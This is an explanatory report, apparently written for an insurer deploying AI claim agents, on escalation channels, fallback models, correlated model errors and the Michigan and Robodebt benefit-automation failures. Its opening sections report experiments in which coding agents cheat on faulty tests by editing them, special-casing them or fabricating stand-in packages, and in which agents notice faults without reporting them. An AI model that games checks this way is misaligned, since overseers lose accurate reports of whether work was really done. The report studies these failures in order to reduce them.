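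Claude Opus 4.1 mostly cheated by changing the tests. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective at reducing its cheating, but agents could still write code that treated the tests as a special case. An operator may therefore need to restrict what an agent can change as well as give it a way to ask for help. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

### A way out needs a rule to go with it

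Gomez separated the effect of a reporting channel from that of a rule against cheating. The experiment used nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected valid solutions. The channel let an agent report a problem to a person. The rule, a written policy, prohibited changing the tests or building expected answers into the program. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition.

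| Cheating rate | No policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The channel alone helped less than the policy alone, and the two together worked best. Agents used the channel in 16.4% of runs without the policy and 26.4% with it. The share of problems solved hardly changed, from 50.6% with neither measure to 52.5% with both. A short instruction in the prompt not to cheat, without the channel or the policy document, left the cheating rate at 16.9%.

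With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheating rate fell from 55.6% to 24.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 24.4% to 17.8%. The drop for Flash, from 11 to 8 of 45 runs, could easily be chance. With only the channel or only the policy, Flash cheated more often than at baseline.

Agents often noticed the faulty tests without reporting them. Across all conditions, including the one with only a short instruction, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but in their submitted answers in only 11.8%. Agents sent 154 reports through the channel, and 153 correctly identified the fault. For the insurer, such a report could matter more than the claim that prompted it, because a faulty form affects every claim that uses it.

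Nine problems are a small basis for a general conclusion. Without either measure, the cheating rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, so a different selection could have produced different averages. Gomez also left out six models that cheated in fewer than 8% of the initial runs. Those same runs generally served as the baseline, so some of the remaining models may have started with a high rate by chance, which would exaggerate the improvement. The prompt also told agents that reporting was always better than cheating, so even agents given only the channel were advised to use it.

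In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) found no benefit from the same channel in a different setting. The agents had to prepare software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain. The tests could pass only if an agent built a stand-in for the package or changed the tests, and Matter counted both as cheating. Two models made 16 runs under each condition.

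| Measures | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Luna: runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting channel | 16 | 16 |
| Channel and general policy | 16 | 5 |
| Channel and policy with a rule against stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| Strict instruction to stop and report | 3 | 0 |
| Strict instruction and channel, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the channel when it was the only measure. The task may explain part of the difference from Gomez's results. Both experiments tested Luna, which cheated in 15.6% of runs at Gomez's baseline but in every run at Matter's. A model given a faulty test can still write an honest solution, but one missing a package can only report the problem or invent a replacement.

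Naming the forbidden act made a large difference. The general policy prohibited fake data but did not mention replacement packages. For the insurer, "never enter a treatment that no document shows" is likely to work better than "do not guess". But in earlier runs with a different agent program, some agents quoted a specific rule against stand-ins and then built one anyway, describing it as part of the normal set-up.

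Keeping an agent from cheating does not necessarily make it stop. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3.5-Plus cheated in only three of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it continued to the 60-step limit. When Matter added the channel and ended the run after a report, the model reported failure in 15 of 16 runs.

Other instructions can make an agent less likely to use an exit. Repo2Run, an existing program, reminds the agent at every step to pass the tests. With the strict instruction and a proper escalation tool, Qwen3.5-Plus still passed the impossible tests in 13 of 16 runs. After Matter replaced the main prompt and removed the reminder, the model never passed the tests and escalated every time. Matter made both changes together, so it isn't clear which had more effect. The results in the table and those with Repo2Run also rest on only two missing packages. Still, an insurer that tells its agent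 at every step to settle the claim should check whether that message leads the agent to ignore the instruction to ask for help.

### Asking too soon

Making escalation easy can also lead an agent to escalate a fault that a retry would have cleared. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the sandbox sometimes rejected two calls and then worked again. When agents had the escalation tool, ten of 816 runs with this fault ended in a ticket and no repair. Nine of the ten came from GPT-5.6 Terra, otherwise one of the best models at stopping in time.

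With the tool, Terra's success rate on repairs with transient faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a net loss of 13 repairs out of 204, which was not statistically significant. Five of the 13 came from runs with the other transient fault, for which the researchers reported no premature escalations. Across all eight models combined, the tool lowered success on either transient fault by at most one percentage point.

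Terra filed all nine of its premature tickets after the file editor failed. It escalated in nine of the 15 runs in which the editor failed first, but in none of the 87 in which an ordinary command failed first. The agents could continue without the editor. In ten runs, Terra or Kimi switched to ordinary commands after an editor failure and produced a repair, although only five of the repairs passed the tests.

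One remedy is to have code retry transient faults before the agent decides whether to escalate. In a follow-up test with the smaller Qwen model, the code retried up to twice, waiting one second and then two. This cleared the sandbox fault in all 102 runs, but the agent had also got past it every time without these retries. The researchers did not try the method on Terra, where it might have prevented the early tickets.

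The downside of asking too soon depends on who answers, and in most of these experiments nobody did. Filing a ticket ended the run in the main ImpasseBench experiment, as did raising a flag in ImpossibleBench. Gomez's agents received an automatic receipt. In the monitor test, a script removed the fault immediately and without error. In HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask about missing facts, a language model played the person. The results therefore show how often agents ask for help, but not how quickly or well people would respond.

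Suppose 50 of the insurer's claims run into a brief outage each day, and the agent escalates them as readily as Terra did. It would escalate four or five claims a day that it could have settled by retrying. If a clerk promptly replies "try again", these escalations cost about 44 euros a day, less than half the cost of one wrong decision. If nobody replies, nearly 90 such claims will be in a safe hold after 20 working days.

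## Fallback models and what they hide

A fallback avoids such a backlog because every claim gets a decision immediately. The drawback for the insurer depends on what makes that decision.

| Fallback | Example | What the insurer loses | Who learns of it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | A larger model rereads the bill | Money, time and the old calibration | Whoever checks the supplier's invoice |
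| Weaker or older model | Last year's model takes over during an outage | Accuracy, especially on hard claims | Nobody, because the decisions look the same |
| Cached answer | The system uses last week's copy of the policy | Any change in the past week | Nobody, until someone complains |
| Fixed rule | The system refuses any claim without a legible treatment | Everything particular to the claim | The policyholder, who sees only a refusal |

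A stronger model is the easiest fallback to justify. If it costs 1 euro per claim and gets more than 91% of the doubtful claims right, it is a better choice than review by a clerk who never makes mistakes. If clerks are right 95% of the time, the model only needs to be right on 86%. But no model can read a treatment hidden by a fold, so the folded bill still needs a person.

A weaker fallback model can lower performance more than its average results suggest, because it takes over a selected group of tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives an example. Mythos scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, and Fable scored 84.3%. Fable is the same model with extra safeguards, which handed 20.9% of its attempts to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

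Opus alone scored 82.7%, which is 5.3 points below Mythos. But if Fable did as well as Mythos on the attempts it kept, Opus must have scored about 18 points below Mythos on the ones it took over. With so few tasks, part of that gap may be chance. The safeguards may also be triggered more often by work at which Mythos is especially strong, or Opus may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts one.

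### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains in the company's article on fallback why its services almost never use it. He mainly objects that fallback code rarely runs, so a bug can stay hidden for years, and by the time it appears, the engineers who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. Tests often miss such bugs because the conditions that trigger them, such as an overload across many machines, are hard to reproduce. A fallback is also usually worse than the normal method in some way, or the system would use it all the time.

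His example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show an up-to-date shipping speed for every product. The web servers got this information from a supply chain database, which could not keep up because some pages listed 25 or more products. The team gave each web server a cache, a separate process that stored answers to avoid querying the database each time. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

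This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the load locked it up. Every web server process was waiting for the database, so the entire website went down. Amazon's fulfilment centres depended on the same database and stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds. This is one outage, which an engineer chose to support his argument, and when a fallback works there is no outage to report. But the design error is easy to repeat. The team added the cache because the database could not handle the traffic, then made the database the fallback for the cache.

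Gabrielson would rather make the normal method more reliable. A service can also return an error and let the program that called it decide whether to retry, or it can receive the data it needs in advance. Amazon sends security credentials to its cloud servers ahead of time, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short disruption does no harm.

If a second path is essential, he recommends running both paths continuously and sometimes using the second's answer, so that engineers find its faults during normal operation. He also warns that retries can turn into a fallback. A service may need few retries for months, then suddenly depend on them in conditions nobody has tested. Amazon therefore tracks retry rates and alerts its teams when retries become frequent.

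### What carries over to AI models

The insurer's staff are in the same position as Amazon's database. Suppose the main model fails for a day and an older one, which is unsure about half of all claims, takes over. Staff would receive 500 claims instead of 150, which is more than three days' work. A manager could clear the queue by lowering the threshold, but that would cause errors that, unlike the delay, nobody would notice.

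Amazon's failure was obvious because the website stopped loading. When a model misreads a bill, it produces an ordinary refusal, which would not set off an alarm on failed requests. The insurer therefore also needs to count the decisions each mechanism makes and have staff check some of them.

Regular use of the second path needs adapting too. It suits two sources that should return the same data, but sending randomly chosen claims to a weaker model would cause extra errors. The insurer could instead run the fallback on the 150 claims that staff review each day, without acting on the results, and compare its decisions with the clerks'. This takes only computing time. If the fallback must also handle ordinary claims during an outage, the insurer should test it on a sample of those too.

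### Why one model's threshold does not fit another

These comparisons also show what the fallback's confidence scores mean. If the fallback were the supplier's overconfident new version, a threshold of 0.90 would let through far too many errors. Letting the fallback decide when to ask is no safer, since language models differ widely in the accuracy at which they switch from asking to acting.

A fallback can be well calibrated on ordinary claims and still fail because, like a retry, it handles only the claims that the first model was unsure about. Suppose the second model is as good as the first, so 90% of its right decisions and 30% of its wrong ones score above 0.90. If it gets 60% of the 150 doubtful claims right, it accepts 81 right decisions and 18 wrong ones. That is an error rate of 18%, compared with about 3% across all claims, and the errors cost nearly twice as much as reviews would.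 The insurer therefore has to calibrate the fallback on claims that the first model has passed to it.

A supplier can also change which model serves as the fallback. When a safety filter declines a request, developers can let Anthropic pick the substitute, and its choice may change. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can instead name up to three models. An insurer that has calibrated a particular fallback should name it, because even a better model may score on a different scale.

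### Why a second model is not an independent check

The insurer could use the second model as a check and accept a decision only if both models agree. Gabrielson describes a similar method for servers, in which a system waits for two out of three to answer before it responds. Servers often fail for unrelated reasons, such as a fault in a single machine, but two language models may misread a bill for the same reason.

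Suppose each model is wrong on 40% of the 150 doubtful claims, and the insurer sends every disagreement to staff. If the errors are independent, both models are right on 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the claims and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. They agree on 52% of the claims, and 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the shared answers are right.

If the second model is wrong on 70% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of the claims. Each model is wrong on 40% overall, so each is wrong alone on 12%, and both are right on the remaining 48%. They agree on 76% of the claims, and 63% of the shared answers are right.

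| Result for 150 doubtful claims | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 54 | 72 |
| Both models wrong | 24 | 42 |
| Models disagree, so staff review | 72 | 36 |
| Cost of errors and reviews | 3,120 euros | 4,560 euros |

Both arrangements cost more than having staff review all 150 claims, which would cost 1,500 euros. The shared errors also make the models agree more often, so a manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse arrangement. At the insurer's prices, accepting answers on which the models agree saves money only if the second model repeats no more than about one in 16 of the first one's errors.

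*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public ranking, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another ranking, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a more accurate fallback may also be less independent.

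These percentages can't replace the 70% in the insurer's example, because a claim has only two outcomes, so two models that are both wrong about it always agree. The percentages matter when there are more options, such as four treatments that a blurred code might stand for. Suppose each model misreads such a code 40% of the time, independently of the other. If they pick wrong options at random, 87% of the answers they agree on are right. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, 79% are right.

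Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options attract almost everyone, and the models Kim and colleagues studied are now old. But a more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), also found shared errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick the right answer.

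Models can also share confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, this score averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The sample is very small, with only 12 shared wrong answers in one comparison. Still, such errors are the hardest to catch by adding a second model.

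The insurer can measure the overlap on its own settled claims. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of answer pairs in which both models make the same mistake by the number in which at least one model is wrong. In the insurer's example, the result is 25% if the errors are independent and 54% if the second model repeats 70% of the first one's errors.

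### What AI providers have told their users

A company that rents a model may not know that a fallback has happened, because the provider controls which model answers. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of models behind a router, a program that chooses between them (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, ChatGPT also switched users from GPT-5 Thinking to a smaller version as a fallback after 3,000 messages in a week.

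In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). As The Decoder pointed out, users got no notification, so they had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it. OpenAI later described a "Used GPT-5" note that appeared under some of these replies, as quoted by a user in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum.

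OpenAI used another fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. If a request looked like a possible cyberattack, OpenAI could send it to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, request logs would show which model had answered, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI also acknowledged that legitimate work might trigger the switch. For suspicious requests to its later cybersecurity models, OpenAI may instead temporarily withdraw access. Requests then return an error, so users can tell that they were not answered.

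When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it promised in the launch announcement to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry in Fable's place. But for requests about developing advanced AI models, the original system card described safeguards that would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). These would make Fable less effective by methods such as changing the prompt, without switching to another model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

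A hidden change of this kind is harder to detect than a switch to another model, because a log of model names would show nothing unusual. The day after the launch, following protests from researchers, Anthropic announced that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". His article describes the original measure as a switch to a less capable model, which the original system card had ruled out.

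Anthropic's apps now display a notice when they switch models and label each reply with the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, which is close to a safe hold. The safety filters check everything the model reads, including files, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's message is harmless.

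Developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models have to enable fallback themselves, and they can still miss some switches. After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Every reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, but only the substitute's first reply includes the marker for a switch. A program that checks only for the marker could count one fallback when the substitute has answered ten times.

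Outside testers ran into similar problems with Fable. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one group found that the switch to Opus appeared in a separate log entry instead of the response. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, published scores that blended answers from Fable and Opus. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute has since changed its testing software to record which model produced each response, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains.

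A low average fallback rate can hide much higher rates for some kinds of request. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but Vals AI found that Fable refused almost all questions about biology and cybersecurity. If an insurer used such a model, claims with toxicology reports might go to the fallback model much more often than dental bills. The insurer should count fallbacks separately for each type of claim.

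### When any answer beats none

Anthropic argues that falling back to a capable older model serves users better than refusing to answer. Microsoft recommends fallback when there is another way to reach the user's goal, and mentions systems that are safety-critical, must respond quickly or have a legal duty to stay available. It suggests telling users about the fallback or letting them choose it when the stakes are high. Microsoft also counts handing over to a person as a fallback, and warns that the signal for that person to take over may be unclear or come too late.

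Even Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. If an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write the flights on whiteboards. The whiteboards are hard to read and may contain mistakes, but passengers still need to find their gates.

The insurer's choice between the fallback and a review depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose a policyholder needs treatment abroad at three in the morning, and the hospital asks whether the insurer will pay. If the fallback has a 40% chance of being wrong, its answer costs 40 euros on average, while a review costs 10. The fallback is worth using if the delay would cost more than 30 euros, which is likely for urgent treatment but not for the folded bill. The insurer could also guarantee a limited payment that night and have a clerk make the final decision in the morning.

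Fallback can also make sense during an outage. Suppose an older model, with its own threshold, settles 600 of the day's 1,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. Those mistakes cost 3,000 euros, while reviewing the same claims would cost 6,000 euros and take staff four days. The other 400 claims can wait in a safe hold or go to staff. An outage is also easy to announce. When the supplier of GPT-5.3-Codex returned errors in July 2026, GitHub automatically rerouted requests and told customers on its public status page (GitHub, 2026).

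### Conditions for using a fallback

The insurer should test a fallback before it needs one. Besides running it on escalated claims every day, the insurer can switch off the main model for an hour on a quiet day and see how many claims reach staff. This might reveal a problem like Amazon's, which appeared only when many parts failed together.

The fallback needs its own threshold. At the insurer's prices, at least 90% of the decisions it accepts must be right. If staff check 29 of these decisions and find no mistakes, the insurer can be 95% confident that the fallback meets this standard. If they find one mistake, they need a sample of at least 46 for the same confidence. When no threshold passes the test, every claim that reaches the fallback should go to a person.

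As with retries, the insurer should record every attempt. For a fallback, it should also record which model or rule made the decision, and its version. The insurer should tell the policyholder that a fallback decided her claim and how to ask for a person.

A named person should get an alert when the fallback starts and another if it handles more claims than expected. The insurer might let an older model run for four hours, then put new claims in a safe hold unless that person extends the limit and records why. Without a time limit, a temporary default can take over a caseworker's job, as it did in two benefit systems.

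## Two benefit systems that put a default in place of a caseworker

Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department each automated a job that caseworkers had done. Both systems applied fixed rules and were not AI models in the modern sense. They produced no confidence score, so no threshold could send a doubtful case to a person. When two records disagreed, each system sent the claimant a request for an explanation and applied a default if no usable answer came. The insurer would do the same if it wrote to the policyholder about her folded bill and, when she didn't reply, recorded that she had forged it.

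### How silence became fraud in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) launched in October 2013. The older system had required a person to review accusations of fraud, according to an article reproduced in testimony to the Maryland General Assembly. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that, as the new system was introduced, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated such cases.

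Suppose a claimant earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She draws $300 a week in benefits for the other nine weeks and truthfully reports no income. Based on the plaintiffs' allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, her case would go as follows.

1. MiDAS divides the $5,200 by 13 weeks, which gives $400 for every week, including the nine without work.
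2. It compares the $400 with her reports of zero and flags her claim.
3. It sends a questionnaire to her online account with the agency, without giving the reason for the suspicion. One question asks whether she intentionally gave false information.
4. If she picks an incriminating answer, or doesn't reply within ten days, the system records that she knowingly deceived the agency.
5. The agency demands the $2,700 in benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, $13,500 in all. She has 30 days to appeal before the state can take money from her wages and tax refunds.

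Many claimants were unlikely to reply. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits and checking their accounts. The plaintiffs said other questionnaires never went out, and that many people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the supervisors breached clearly established law. But the ruling's account of the facts, published by FindLaw, also says that failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding.

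A short conversation could have settled some of these cases. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment for each week, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. A clerk who added the two weeks together would probably have seen why the figures differed.

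### What the state found when it looked again

The state later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share the state reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
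| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

An earlier review of 22,427 computer-only findings had put the error rate even higher, at 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS had no information about intent, because a wage record can't show whether someone lied or made a mistake, so it applied the default.

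The comparison is informative because the same system flagged both groups in the same period, and the same agency reviewed them. But nobody assigned the cases to investigators at random, so investigators may have received cases with better evidence, for instance because the claimant had replied. The table also omits every accusation that an investigator dropped, so we can't tell from it how many false findings the staff prevented. It is also uncertain which cases belong in each group. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but in August it counted only 22,589 referred to an investigator.

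The 44% is not a good result either. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Staff had evidently let the averaging stand. All other reasons led to reversals in only about 13% of the cases reviewed by then. Some of the claimants whose wages were averaged may still have been overpaid, because the agency also reversed a finding when the employer wouldn't supply weekly figures.

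Suppose investigators had also reviewed the computer-only cases, raising the share of correct findings from 15% to 56%. By the rule for reviewers who make mistakes, a review would have been worthwhile as long as it cost less than 41% of the cost of a false accusation. If that cost is the invented claimant's $13,500 demand, the limit is about $5,500, far more than the cost of a phone call. But about 17,700 of the 40,195 findings would still have been wrong.

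### A year's pay, spread over every fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income benefit recipients declared with the totals their employers reported to the tax office. The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but those totals often covered a whole year, so the scheme averaged them into fortnightly amounts. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) explains this method in an overview reproduced from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme.

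Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a A$500 fortnightly benefit. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. This person earned nothing while on the benefit, so the correct debt is zero.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's total for the year | 13 × A$2,000 | A$26,000 |
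| Averaged income per fortnight | A$26,000 / 26 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on that income | A$500 − 0.5 × A$900 | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | 13 × A$450 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with 10% penalty | A$5,850 × 1.10 | A$6,435 |

If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, averaging over those dates would have put the income in the right fortnights and produced no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year instead. For someone with irregular shifts, even exact dates would not have been enough to put the income in the right fortnights.

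To avoid the debt, the recipient had to show what they had earned and when, which usually meant finding payslips. The department asked about income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business or wouldn't help. When a recipient supplied no payslips or other accepted details, the system used the average.

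It could do the same to someone who replied honestly. A recipient who logged in and correctly confirmed the A$26,000 got no warning that the system would spread it over the year. Officials had also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

Previously, caseworkers reviewed about 20,000 of these mismatches each year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient, and if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to provide more specific pay records. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

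The government wanted to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken the caseworkers about 43 years at their old pace. After the full launch in September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 letters a week. That speed made a default appealing, but the Commission noted that the caseworkers had probably already found most of the overpaid money, because they had started with the largest mismatches.

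Only about 40% of recipients made contact in pilots in 2015, so officials could have predicted that the default would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

### Warnings that reached people who could have acted

Officials heard repeatedly that averaging was wrong, beginning before the scheme started.

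| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Department lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet leaves out averaging and says that no new law is needed |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service tells the minister about false debts | Ministers defend the scheme |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members set aside debts based on averaging | The department corrects those cases and keeps averaging |
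| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | The department leaves the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone can't support a debt | The government settles a court case and stops the practice in November |

The tribunal is the most instructive of these because it was a working form of escalation. Its members had the authority to decide cases, and several found the underlying fault. But the department obtained other evidence for the person who had appealed and otherwise ignored the decisions. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. Each correction therefore closed one case without exposing the general problem. A successful retry can hide a fault in the same way when it is recorded only in a log that nobody reads.

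One outside check even made the scheme harder to stop. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information available. Ministers and officials then cited this finding as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that it had caused at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. From 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

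Compensation took longer. Victims reopened an earlier A$112 million settlement after the Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that funded the class action went to the appeals court in August over its own payout.

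### Mostly constant error

Michigan's main errors were in the rules from the first day. In October 2013, MiDAS averaged wages and treated people who didn't reply as guilty, and it still did so when the agency switched off automatic findings in August 2015. The state published no month-by-month error rates, so drift is possible, but its figures don't show any. Computer-only findings added at least 1,800 people a month to the number accused, and the harm to each of them grew as deadlines passed and the state took their tax refunds.

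According to the plaintiffs, the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. A manager who watched only the fund's balance would have concluded that the system was working and the state was catching more fraud.

In Australia, too, averaging was wrong from the start. The scheme's later growth was mostly deliberate, since the government twice extended it to more financial years. The closest thing to drift was in how officials understood averaging. In 2017 a department lawyer defended it as a "last resort", when it was already used for three-quarters of the people in the online system. Nobody seems to have decided to make it the normal method, but the pilots had made that outcome foreseeable.

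In both cases the errors were visible early, and the people who received the demands could often see at once that something was wrong. In Michigan, lawyers and academics warned of the problem. Steve Gray, a law professor, was among the critics in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), and a memo bearing his name had gone to the US Department of Labor that June. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, later pressed for a full review. The agency stopped the automatic findings after 22 months, and the review took another two years, until August 2017.

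In Australia, recipients, journalists, welfare groups and tribunal members raised the alarm. Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the scheme for the Commission, told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about averaging in 2017. The government gave in only after two recipients took it to the Federal Court in 2019. That was five years after the first legal warning and more than three years after the full launch.

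### What a review step could and could not have fixed

Escalation would have helped where the problem was a missing fact. The invented Australian needed someone to ask the employer for the dates of the job, and Martin needed someone to compare two pay records. Caseworkers in both places had done this kind of work before.

Escalating to a person would have done much less about a bad rule. In 2015 Australia ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures when a recipient didn't respond. Averaging those figures was unlawful even when staff did it. Michigan's plaintiffs similarly said that after August 2015 the agency's reviewers exercised no more discretion than the software. In 2021, when staff had to review every accusation, a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he still got daily calls about similar problems, though his account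 doesn't show how often the reviewers were wrong.

In a newer Australian system, assessors interview older people who need care at home, but an algorithm sets the funding. The assessors may not override it, even if they consider the result clinically wrong. The Ombudsman has asked for the law to be changed so that they can, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

Sending more cases to an official doesn't fix the problem either if superiors overrule that official. In 2014, lawyers at Australia's department correctly advised that the law would have to change, but the department went ahead without the change. In Michigan, the plaintiffs alleged that officials removed judges from fraud cases after the judges expressed concern about the process.

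Pressure finally worked when it came from bodies the agencies could not overrule. Michigan's legislature banned fraud findings based only on computer-detected mismatches, and a federal court settlement bound the agency to its reforms. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended bringing tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues to senior officials and letting independent experts examine the rules of automated systems. It also proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, but according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), the government had still not said when it would publish a draft.

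Both agencies could also have made a safe hold the default when a claimant did not reply, with no debt or penalty until a staff member had evidence. A missed letter would then have cost the claimant nothing. The state would have recovered some real overpayments late or never, and staff could not have reviewed all of the hundreds of thousands of mismatches. But they could have started with the largest, as Australia's caseworkers did, and dropped those too small to cover the cost of recovery.

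At the insurer, a safe hold protects the policyholder with the folded bill while a clerk rings the clinic. It does not help if one of the insurer's rules misreads every bill from that clinic. The clerk may correct dozens of these claims without having the authority to suspend the rule, so someone else must have that authority, and the clerk must know who.

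## Naming the person who must answer, and making sure they can

The insurer's rota needs names for two jobs, deciding doubtful claims and stopping the system when it goes wrong, and a deputy for each.

### From an open case to a decision

The insurer could handle every escalation in the same order.

1. Before each shift, the claims manager puts a duty lead and a deputy on the rota. Clerks take escalated claims from a common queue, and whoever takes a claim becomes its named person. Until then, the duty lead is its named person. The rota also lists the manager who can suspend a rule or switch off the system, with a deputy.
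2. The claims manager checks competence and authority. Each clerk decides a sample of settled claims without seeing the system's answers. Their accounts must let them pay, refuse and reopen claims up to a stated sum. A test ticket at the start of the shift confirms that alerts reach the duty lead and the deputy.
3. The system sends a ticket for each doubtful claim and starts a clock. A clerk must acknowledge the ticket within 15 minutes by accepting the claim, because an automatic receipt proves only that the message arrived. After 15 minutes the duty lead gets an alert, and after 30 the deputy does.
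4. The claim stays in a safe hold until someone decides it. If the deputy doesn't respond either, the alert goes to the claims manager and the hold continues. No amount of waiting turns into a payment or a refusal.
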